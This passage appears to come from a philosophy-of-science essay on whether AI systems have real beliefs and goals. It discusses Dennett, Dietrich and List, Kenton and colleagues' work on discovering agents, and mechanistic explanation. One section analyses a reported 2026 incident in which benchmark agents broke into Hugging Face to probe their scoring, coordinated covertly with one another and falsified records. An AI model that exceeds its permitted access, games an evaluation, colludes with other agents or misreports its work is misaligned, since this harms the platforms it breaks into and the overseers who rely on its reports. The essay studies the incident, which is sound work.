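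Still, the goal sentence determines less than the chess engine's score does. The engine's code fixes how the score leads to a move, whereas the language agent's code guarantees only that the model receives the sentence. The model's response depends on its training, and it may misinterpret the sentence or give more weight to something else in its input. If deleting the sentence changes the agent's behaviour, the goal is one of the causes, but the agent may have other goals and may not be maximising anything.

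Suppose now that the hospital's assistant is a single neural network trained on past records. Training adjusted all its weights together until the flags scored well, and no line of code specifies how bad it is to miss an illness. Anyone who wants to change that value alone must first find what in the network encodes it, if anything does, and then make sure the change leaves the risk estimates as they were. How far researchers have got with this search is an empirical matter, but there is also the philosophical question of whether it can be reasonable to believe in such states before anyone has located them.

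### Preferences as unobservables

Dietrich and List think that, at least for people, a theory of choice can be about the states that produce choices, even if choices are the only evidence. They compare economics with other sciences whose evidence is much narrower than their subject. Archaeologists use pots and pans to develop theories about how people lived, and palaeobiologists use fossils and rocks to develop theories about how life evolved. The phrase "revealed preference" also suggests that choices reveal something other than choices. Besides, a science's evidence tends to grow. Physicists' theories included the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it.

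Their positive argument has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decision-making posit preferences and beliefs, in the sense that every acceptable version of the theories contains something that plays those roles.
2. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that what our best theories posit is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

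Dietrich and List conclude that we should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. In their argument, a state counts as a preference, or at least shows a sign of being one, if it motivates action in the right way, regardless of what it feels like to want something. The argument does not favour utility functions in particular. They leave the question of whether people maximise anything to research, and they mention Simon's alternative, satisficing, in which a person takes an option that is good enough.

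They use an example from Amartya Sen to show that the issue matters in practice. A dinner guest who likes big apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When only the medium and small apples are offered, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on preferences about which apple to eat in particular company. These hypotheses fit the two choices equally well, but they differ about what goes on in the guest's mind, and perhaps about what the guest would do if nobody were watching. Asking the guest might show which is right, but an economist who regards the hypotheses as one theory has no reason to ask.

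An as-if reader will attack premise 2. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that scientists can accept a theory because it is right about everything observable, without believing the rest. Dietrich and List answer that scientists do not normally pick and choose among the things a successful theory posits. That answer is fair for electrons, which physicists' best theories cannot do without, but weaker for the hospital's assistant, because the hypothesis of a copied cut-off fits the recorded flags just as well without positing costs. Until some test favours a model that includes costs, the argument gives no reason to believe in them. The argument works best where models with beliefs and preferences have already outperformed models without them, which has to be established case by case for trained networks.

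Mentalism does not require reducing beliefs to brain processes. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not replace decision theory with neuroscience, but accuse them of confusing the mind with the brain. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food there. If the smell of food now comes from the living room, we can use the same explanation to predict that the cat will go there. It would be hopeless to try to make that prediction by revising an account of the cat's individual neurons. The most useful explanation may therefore be about what the cat believes and wants, even if everything about its mind depends on its brain.

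### Whether the lower level does all the causing

If the brain fixes everything about the mind, beliefs may seem to cause nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument based on what he called the exclusion principle. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, state the principle roughly as follows. If a lower-level property is causally sufficient for an effect, then a different, higher-level property that depends on it does not cause that effect. Here, "depends" means that the higher-level property cannot change unless something at the lower level changes.

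In the chess engine, a pattern of voltages stores the score, and that pattern, with the rest of the hardware, is enough to produce the move. The score cannot change unless some voltage changes. The exclusion principle then implies that the score does not cause the move, even though the programmer has just changed the engine's play by changing the score. The same reasoning would imply that software bugs, and most other supposed causes outside fundamental physics, don't cause anything. This is a reason to doubt the principle, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it.

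Stephen Yablo argued that sufficient conditions are often too specific to be causes. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck only at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red, so the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause. Under the condition Yablo called proportionality, a cause should include what the effect needed and leave out what made no difference.

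The proportionality condition suits utilities well. The chess engine kept its queen because a queen scores more than a rook, and it would have done the same if the queen had scored 8 or 10. The engine's choice of move depends only on the order of the scores, so that order is the proportional cause. But proportionality alone is too crude a test for causes. If the pigeon also pecked whenever a bell rang, "red or accompanied by a bell" would match its pecking better than "red", but few people would call being red or accompanied by a bell the real cause of its pecking at the triangle. One can also reply that proportionality makes for better explanations, but that the scarlet still caused the peck.

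Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. In one of their examples, water boils in a closed flask and the flask cracks. One molecule produces the crack by striking the glass hard enough to break a bond, but the boiling guaranteed that some molecule would do so. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that suitable events happen in the hardware without being one of those events. A program explanation contains information that a full account of the molecule would lack, namely that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed.

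On this account a belief or a utility can explain an action without producing it, by guaranteeing that some internal state does. But that guarantee is too easy to get. Suppose we fit a utility function to the assistant's flags and say the assistant has that function only in the sense that it chooses accordingly. Having the function then guarantees that some state inside the assistant produces those flags. The as-if reader can accept program explanations of this kind without giving up anything. The explanations would be the same for an assistant that weighs costs and one that copied a cut-off.

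List and Menzies reject Kim's principle by defining causation as making a difference. On their definition, one property causes another if the second is present in every relevantly similar situation where the first is present, and absent in every one where the first is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients only at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. The cause was that the dose was at least 150 mg, because any such dose would have worked and any lower dose would have failed. The cause was not that the dose was more than 50 mg, because 100 mg would have failed, or that it was exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would have worked.

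List and Menzies apply this to experiments on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes where a monkey intends to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of individual spikes give the same average rate. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence that encoded the same intention, the monkey would have reached for the same target. The intention, rather than the exact sequence of spikes, therefore made the difference. List and Menzies argue that in such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, and so they use the exclusion principle against Kim.

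Kim anticipated a definition like this and replied that by causation he meant production, which is more than one thing depending on another. List and Menzies ask what production adds to dependence. If it only means that the cause is sufficient for the effect in a wide range of conditions, then a man's taking the contraceptive pill counts as producing his failure to get pregnant. This is a fair objection, although people who think that only mechanisms explain will still want to know how the intention moves the arm. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim's problem depends on a slanted conception of causation, but objects that List and Menzies put too much weight on whether a higher-level cause would still have its effect if it were realised differently at the lower level.

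This distinction is useful for AI systems because people can test it. The chess engine should play the same moves on a different processor if it searches to the same depth. An experimenter could also reword the Smallville resident's party goal without changing its meaning. If the resident still plans the party, the planning depends on what the goal means. If a synonym stops the planning, the exact wording matters, and "it wants to hold a party" describes the cause poorly.

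The definition gives a less simple answer for the hospital's assistant, because the answer depends on which alternatives count as relevantly similar. Even if the accurate-belief model is right, an assistant that doubled the odds and treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm would flag the same patients. If that assistant counts as relevantly similar, only the threshold makes a difference, and not the combination of beliefs and costs that produces it, much as the as-if reader would say. If the relevant alternatives change one factor at a time, every change moves the threshold, so the beliefs and the costs are separate causes. List and Menzies allow the choice of alternatives to vary with context and discipline. The supplier's update changes the estimates but not the costs, so the relevant alternatives for the hospital are those that change one factor at a time. But these are possible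 only if the assistant is built so that one factor can change without the other.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

All these accounts depend on what would have happened if things had been different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by how they would respond to a change in the world outside them. On this definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets the most profitable price is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An earlier proposal defined agents by how far an objective compresses the description of their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this proposal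 may count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it 0, so the expected utility of going right is the chance of finding the cheese that way:

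EU(right) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. The table shows the best choice for this case and for three changes to the world.

| Chance of ending up where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Expected utility of going right | Expected utility of going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
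| 75% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 25% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 25% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

An ordinary causal graph of the example has three variables:

choice → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer, with one variable for the rule that governs each of these. The mouse's decision rule governs the choice, the slipperiness of the ice governs how position depends on choice, and the location of the cheese governs whether a position has cheese in it. If the mouse learns of changes to the ice or the cheese and adapts to them, the second layer is:

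slipperiness → decision rule ← location of the cheese

These arrows point backwards in time, because the mouse's rule depends on things that take effect only after it has chosen. We would expect this if the mouse chooses for the sake of consequences.

Further interventions show which consequence the mouse is pursuing. If the experimenter makes the chance of finding cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese is not a means to anything else in the graph, and the mouse adapts to the cheese's location as long as its choice affects whether it gets there. The method therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility.

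Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) state in *Discovering agents* that the method works for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions. The choice of variables affects which agents appear in the resulting graph. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, an actor whose utility is the critic's rating and a critic whose utility is accuracy. A coarser graph contains one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate.

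The method's assumptions are a more serious limitation for a mentalist. The proof that it recovers the right graph assumes that every agent maximises expected utility after every intervention, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. The proof therefore shows that the method correctly identifies decisions and utilities if the system is an optimiser, but it doesn't establish whether the system is one. The experiments also only change the world and record the policy, so they can show that consequences shape what the mouse does, but not that the mouse has anything inside it that represents cheese.

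### Whether retraining counts as adapting

Most systems trained by reinforcement learning stop changing when training ends. If someone then alters the effects of their actions, they behave as before, as the thermostat does when someone connects it to an air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues accept that the trained policy of such a system is therefore not, in general, an agent by their definition. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because retraining in the altered world would have produced a different policy. Likewise, a thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater.

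A recommendation system shows why one might want to count retraining as part of how a system responds to change. Developers worried that a system rewarded for clicks would push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But if developers fit that model to past users' behaviour, a change in how recommendations alter people's opinions will change the predictions, and therefore the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that in this case the system can influence opinions in a goal-directed way, which a tester who examined only the finished policy would miss.

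If we count the process that created a system, though, a doorstop together with its designer is also an agent, because the designer would have made a thicker one for a door with a bigger gap, even though only the designer adapts. It seems better to decide whether to count that process by what needs explaining. If the question is why the assistant's threshold is 20%, retraining counts, because other penalties in training would have led to another threshold. But if the hospital wants to know what the installed assistant will do next week, when false alarms become half as harmful, knowing that a retrained assistant would have adapted doesn't help.

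A system can also adapt while its weights stay frozen. A chess engine that receives new rules for how the knight moves will choose different moves with the same scoring function. A language agent may change its plans after reading that a tool now deletes files instead of copying them. In one sense neither policy has changed, since each is responding to a new observation. Ryan Carey raised a related objection in a comment on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a forum post about the paper. He argued that the definition works when someone has already sorted the variables into the graph's two layers, but that the variables in a physical system are not already sorted. It is unclear, for instance, whether a spinal reflex is a policy. Kenton and colleagues separate the layers for the mouse by supposing that it plays many times and learns only between rounds. For a language agent that learns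 from its instructions in the middle of a task, the experimenter has to decide where one round ends and the next begins.

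## The view that agent descriptions pick out real patterns

The programmer of a chess engine can point to the number that makes it keep its queen, but its opponent can anticipate its moves without knowing that number. She assumes the engine is trying to win, asks what a good player would do in its position, and prepares for that move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The predictions are rough. Dennett thought that in chess they usually eliminate only about 90% of the legal moves. But they take little effort, and people rely on them whenever they deal with one another.

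In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between the as-if reading and mentalism to explain why the stance works. He argues that talk of beliefs and desires describes a pattern in behaviour that exists whether or not anyone notices it, but that nothing inside the agent has to match the description piece by piece.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett starts with a printed picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white dots, so the picture shows five black bars. A faulty printer then flips some dots at random. Sending an exact copy as a list of dots takes 900 bits. On Dennett's test, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than this list. Otherwise the data are random, by a definition he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

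Suppose the printer flips nine dots. The sender can state the rule for the bars and add the positions of the nine exceptions. Ten bits can identify one position among 900, so the exceptions take 90 bits. If the printer flips a quarter of the dots, listing their positions one at a time would take 2,250 bits, which is longer than the full list. But an efficient code for errors at that rate needs only about 730 bits, so even these blurred bars are a real pattern. If each dot has an even chance of being flipped, the rule saves nothing.

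A shorter description can exist without anyone having found it, but which description people use depends on their purposes. Sometimes they need every exception, and sometimes "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is enough.

The hospital assistant's flags pass the test. A list of which of 1,000 patients it flagged takes 1,000 bits, but if staff know each patient's true risk, the much shorter rule "it flags every patient whose risk is at least 20%" gives them the same information. The accurate-belief and inflated-belief models also pass, but they are two longer ways of stating the same pattern.

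### What a higher level gains, and what it costs

Dennett's main example is the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are on, and be off otherwise. This rule has no exceptions, and an observer who applies it to every cell can predict the whole future of the grid.

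Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears every four ticks, one cell further down and one further to the right. Predicting its position after 400 ticks cell by cell takes about 10,000 applications of the rule, since the rule has to be applied to about 25 cells at each tick. Someone who treats the glider as a single object can just divide 400 by 4 and move it 100 cells along the diagonal. This second prediction is wrong if the glider hits something, so generalisations about gliders, unlike the rule for cells, need a clause such as "provided nothing gets in the way".

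Gliders and similar objects can serve as the parts of a computer, and a computer can play chess. One estimate that Dennett quotes puts a self-reproducing machine of this kind at about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. To predict the chess computer's next move from the cells, an observer would have to follow trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who knows that the machine plays chess can look for a good move instead. This prediction fails if the program plays badly or if stray debris breaks the machine mid-game. Dennett thinks the simpler method is often worth using despite such errors. Someone who bets on a simple pattern and allows for its failures may win as much money as a rival whose method is more accurate but slower.

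### How this differs from the as-if reading and from mentalism

Friedman could accept all these predictions without making any claim about why they succeed. Dennett thinks their success shows something about the world. A sailor does better off the coast of Maine with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows correctly where the rocks are. Astrologers also see patterns in events, but nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns. This is Dennett's answer to the view, which Rajcic and Søgaard hold about goals, that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind.

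Dennett also thinks such patterns are causal. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters matters less than changing what readers take them to mean. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. This doesn't follow, because a flagpole's shadow predicts the pole's height without causing it. The sign is a convincing example because the owner can change it and count the customers, but the test of shorter description requires no such intervention. A description of an agent can therefore pick out a real pattern without explaining anything in Woodward's sense.

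The contrast with mentalism is clearest with Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists, in a cleaner form, as structures in the brain. Dennett made his printed bars in just that way, with a program that drew perfect bars and then added errors. But he also made bars without starting from perfect ones. He scattered dots most thickly around five centre lines, then repeatedly picked a window of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges, although no step referred to a bar. Evolution and learning may work like this. For example, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without anything in the bird having to represent them.

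A careful observer can tell the two sets of bars apart, because the second process more often puts an edge one dot out of place. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference. Ignoring it is reasonable while conditions stay the same, but not when they change, as the case of an assistant with a copied cut-off showed.

Dietrich and List's mentalism is closer to Dennett's view than Fodor's is, because they don't expect to find preferences written in the brain. But they still think preferences are states that underlie choices, whereas Dennett thinks statements about belief indirectly measure a complicated set of dispositions to behave.

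### Success of the stance as evidence of agency

Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict usefully and in enough detail by taking the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He proposes that the stance's success is evidence that a system is an agent, but isn't what makes it one. On his view, if it is useful to ascribe beliefs and goals to an AI system, and especially if we cannot explain its behaviour well without them, we have good evidence that it is an agent. Agency is the first of List's three conditions for free will. The others are that the system has alternatives to choose from and that its own beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He doesn't claim that any current system meets all three.

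The stance's success is better evidence of agency the less often the stance would succeed with systems that are not agents. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive because examiners fail people who can't. Language models, however, learn from text that people wrote, and descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires fit what people write. Those descriptions will therefore fit much of a model's output even if the model has learned only which words tend to follow which, so their usefulness is weak evidence that it is an agent. Their indispensability would be much stronger evidence, but establishing it would require showing that the best descriptions without beliefs or goals do worse, preferably in situations unlike anything in the training text.

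List adds that the demand for explainable AI gives developers a reason to build systems with stable belief-like and goal-like states. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence that existing systems have such states.

### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, examine what an observer can say about a system's goals from its behaviour alone. They represent the system as a transducer, which consists of a probability distribution over the system's next output and a rule that takes that output and the next input and gives a new transducer. The new transducer describes how the system will behave from then on. The definition leaves out internal states. A policy is a transducer that takes in sensor readings and outputs actions.

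A second transducer, the teleo-environment, represents what an observer supposes the agent to believe and want. It takes in the actions and puts out sensor readings, together with a signal of "success" or "nothing" that the agent never sees. S(π, ε) is the probability that success occurs at least once when policy π interacts with teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy does better:

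S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′

If π is the only policy that performs this well, then ε specifies π, and anyone who knows ε can work out exactly what the system will do.

In their proof, McGregor and colleagues make the behaviour itself the condition of success, and we can apply the same method to a lamp that blinks on and off for ever. Each step brings success with probability 1/2, as long as the lamp has kept to the sequence on all earlier steps. After its first departure from the sequence, the lamp enters what they call the doom environment, where success never occurs. A lamp that keeps blinking correctly succeeds with probability 1. A lamp that first goes wrong on the third step gets only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. Correct blinking is therefore the only optimal policy, and an observer may describe the lamp as perfectly rational in pursuing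 this goal.

The same recipe works for any deterministic policy. It cannot work for a policy that chooses at random, because such a policy is a mixture of others and its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. Among all possible policies, the ones that some teleo-environment specifies are therefore exactly the deterministic ones. (This can change if the comparison includes only a restricted class, such as policies without memory.)

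Rational-looking beliefs are just as easy to attribute. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, it will still be optimal after the next action and sensor reading, once the teleo-environment is updated by a form of Bayes' rule. The update also assumes that success has not yet occurred, because after success the agent's actions no longer matter. So an observer who credits the lamp with beliefs can also say that it revises them correctly.

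McGregor and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour has no distinguishing feature except that it is deterministic, and they doubt that anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. Dennett's test, as it stands, doesn't rule out the lamp having a goal, because "it pursues success by alternating" is still much shorter than a list of every blink. To rule it out, he would have to require the agent description to do better than its best rival, here "it alternates", and he would then have to defend the preference for simplicity behind that requirement.

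### Rival descriptions of one agent

Dennett accepts that two good descriptions can conflict. He imagines Brown and Jones each having an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and both predict her well. Occasionally they disagree about what she will do, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same facts. Dennett thinks they can differ by more than scale, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

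Suppose Brown and Jones each get 900 out of 1,000 predictions right. They both miss 40, Brown alone misses 60, and Jones alone misses another 60. If nothing about the cases shows beforehand who will be right, neither can improve his account, and their equal scores give no reason to call either account truer. Dennett concludes that Ella's behaviour contains two real patterns, and that which to use is a practical matter. Keeping both is best, because when Brown and Jones agree, they are right 840 times out of 880, or about 95%, and when they disagree, each is right only half the time.

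Conflicting interpretations are harder to accept as explanations than as forecasts. If Brown says Ella acted on a belief that Jones says she lacked, they cannot both be right about her reason. Dennett replies that interpretations can be refuted, since some can be saved only by adding one bizarre belief after another. He also grants that looking closely enough at the moments before an act would show what Ella was about to do, but says this means giving up the intentional stance for the details of how she works. That is true, but someone who wants to know why she acted has no reason to stay within the stance.

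Researchers can also test AI agents in ways that nobody can test Ella. They can often restart an agent from the same point a thousand times and change one message on each run. Many ties between descriptions of an AI system, like the one between the two models of the hospital's assistant, therefore probably exist because nobody has run the tests that would break them.

### Beliefs that change with the role

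Language models raise a different difficulty because they may give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts. List considers the objection that such answers reflect no stable beliefs at all. For example, a model asked to play a believer in a flat Earth can argue the case fluently, then give the Earth's circumference when asked to play a geography teacher. An observer who took the first answer as evidence of what the model believes would predict the second incorrectly.

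List answers with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training may reward a model only for predicting text, but an accurate internal map of the world could help it do that, so it might acquire belief-like states as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. List also cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal representations of places and dates that held up when the prompts varied. That is evidence that some information persists while the answers change, but not that the answers express it, since a model could represent the Earth as round while arguing that it is flat.

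Suppose researchers put ten questions to a model in each of twenty roles. If the role makes no difference, a list of ten answers describes all 200, and it is natural to call those ten the model's beliefs. If the answers change with the role, the rule that the model answers as each character would may still predict nearly all of them. Both patterns are real, but in the second the beliefs belong to the characters, and the only constant is the model's tendency to play whatever part the context sets. We can find out what an actor believes by talking to her after the play, but it is unclear which of a language model's contexts, if any, counts as offstage. Researchers therefore can't rely on beliefs inferred in one role to predict behaviour in another without further tests, such as experiments that change the model's persona by altering its internal workings.

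### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's early account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they did it to steal solutions to the benchmark. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from two AI safety organisations, concluded instead that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to understand how the benchmark scored them.

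Both accounts use the intentional stance and both are consistent with the break-in, but they make different predictions about what the agents would have done in other circumstances. A third possibility is that the agents were mostly responding to one another. About 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases. The table shows what we would expect from each motive alone.

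| Change made beforehand | Motive: understanding the scoring | Motive: getting the answers | Motive: helping other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn exactly how the scoring works | no intrusion | intrusion | intrusion |
| Agents already have every answer | intrusion | no intrusion | intrusion |
| Agents know the platform holds answers but nothing about scoring | no intrusion | intrusion | intrusion |
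| No agent can contact another | intrusion | intrusion | no intrusion |

Something close to the second change actually happened. Before the intrusion, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the benchmark asked for. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Some even warned newcomers not to look at the answers, which makes little sense if their goal was to get the answers. The belief was apparently false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, and the answers would have passed. Belief-desire explanations are most useful in cases like this, because nobody would predict the agents' behaviour from the actual scoring rules alone.

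The agents might still have wanted worked solutions, which would show the approved way to reach an answer. METR thinks this mattered less to them, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Interest in Hugging Face also fell after the intrusion turned up nothing useful about the scoring. That fits METR's account, but it is weak evidence because many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on LessWrong, also mentions an exception to the pattern, an agent that refused to take part after judging the activity malicious.

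The investigators also read the agents' written reasoning, which is evidence about their motives. But as with the medical models' stated probabilities, what a system writes may not be what drives its choices. The investigators relied heavily on AI assistants to search about 1,300 very long transcripts, and found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents under study had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

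Better evidence would come from rerunning the benchmark in a sealed copy of the environment and making the changes in the table one at a time. If most of the agents lost interest in the platform when told truthfully how the scoring worked, but not when given worked solutions, that would strongly support METR's explanation. The investigators could not run this test with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Researchers could try it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the rest, but the result might not apply to the deactivated model.

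Even a successful test would explain only what the agents did in July, not why they pursued a passing score so persistently. That depends on how OpenAI trained them, which METR's investigation did not cover.

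## The view that only mechanisms explain

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that a model can reproduce a system's behaviour without explaining it. Craver's example is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one along the other adds the logarithms of two numbers and so multiplies the numbers. The answers are close to those a person would give, but a description of how the sticks slide doesn't explain how people multiply. In Craver's view, an explanatory model must describe the parts that produce the behaviour and how they work together. On this view, what Dennett calls a real pattern is something to be explained, and a shorter description of it doesn't explain it.

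### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this idea into a condition. They hold that a mathematical model explains something the brain does only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism. The condition has two clauses:

- The variables in the model correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism.
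- The dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

The hospital's assistant would fail the first clause if it had copied its cut-off from past clinicians, because nothing in it would correspond to the cost ratio in the accurate-belief model. Another assistant might satisfy the first clause but fail the second. For example, it could store a cost ratio and use it when writing letters to patients, but not when deciding which patients to flag.

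Philosophers disagree about how much of the mechanism a model must include to explain behaviour. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, says that a model explains better the more accurate and detailed it is. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, reads the view that only mechanisms explain in this way and criticises it. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reject that reading and say that a model needs to reveal only some of the mechanism. This weaker requirement is easier to defend, because a doctor could read a printout of every weight in the assistant and every multiplication it performs without understanding its behaviour any better.

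### From fitting the data to showing how it works

Craver distinguishes several kinds of model that people tend to confuse. A phenomenal model matches a system's outputs to its inputs but does not describe what happens in between. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear, but nobody now thinks that his epicycles explain why they move. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the behaviour if they existed, but the modeller may not know whether they do. A how-actually model describes the parts that actually produce the behaviour. Many models fall between the last two because they fit some of what scientists know about the mechanism.

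Craver's main example is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 published equations for the action potential, an electrical pulse, in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations gave the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other features. They make the ease with which sodium crosses the cell membrane proportional to m³h, where m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that vary with voltage and time. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, the flow is 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5%, of its maximum. The expression m³h can be read as describing a gate. Sodium would get through only if three particles had each moved into place, each with probability m, and a fourth was not blocking the way, with probability h.

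Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind but did not claim it was correct. They used two variables for sodium because that made the curves easier to fit. They wrote that very different equations would probably have predicted just as well, and that the success of their own was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had imagined. Biologists later identified the proteins that form channels in the membrane and worked out how the channels open and close. In Craver's view, no one could explain the action potential until then.

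The accurate-belief model, the inflated-belief model and the copied cut-off are likewise only how-possibly models until someone tests what the assistant's choices depend on.

Levy argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* that the equations leave out molecular detail on purpose, and so explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. Even Craver accepts that the equations explain a good deal when combined with what biologists know about membranes and ions. Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask what the equations are meant to explain. They explain why the voltage rises and falls, given how the membrane's permeability changes, but not why the permeability changes as it does.

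Adding detail to a model does not make it a how-actually model, one that describes the real mechanism. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, discusses tiger bush, a striped pattern of vegetation in dry regions. The pattern appears on many kinds of soil and with many kinds of plant. Bokulich argues that the more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism behind the stripes, the easier it is to establish that the mechanism is the real one. The same is probably true of neural networks. Researchers may be able to confirm that the assistant combines an estimate of risk with something that tracks costs long before they can say which of its units do so.

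Craver thinks mechanisms matter in practice because someone who knows a mechanism can tell when a familiar regularity will fail. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they went on choosing that end. They had apparently learned a rule about which end to use, not what the trap did. This is good evidence that causes matter, but it doesn't show that hidden parts do. The trap was in plain view, and an animal that understood its effect would have adapted without knowing what the tube was made of. Woodward's account of explanation already requires an understanding of such effects.

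### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists and neuroscientists argued about these questions in the early 2010s as they apply to human beings. Bayesian models describe perception and thought as reasoning with probabilities. In these models, the mind starts with a prior, which is how probable it considers each possibility before seeing the evidence, and then revises it according to the rules of probability.

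A standard example is judging the height of a ridge by sight and touch together. If their errors are independent, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, the best estimate is an average that weights each sense in proportion to one over the square of its typical error. Suppose sight is typically off by 1 mm and touch by 2 mm. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to ¼, so sight gets 80% and touch 20%. If a blurred picture raises the error of sight to 2 mm, each gets 50%. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks added noise to what people saw in an experiment of this kind, and found that they shifted towards touch by about as much as the formula requires.

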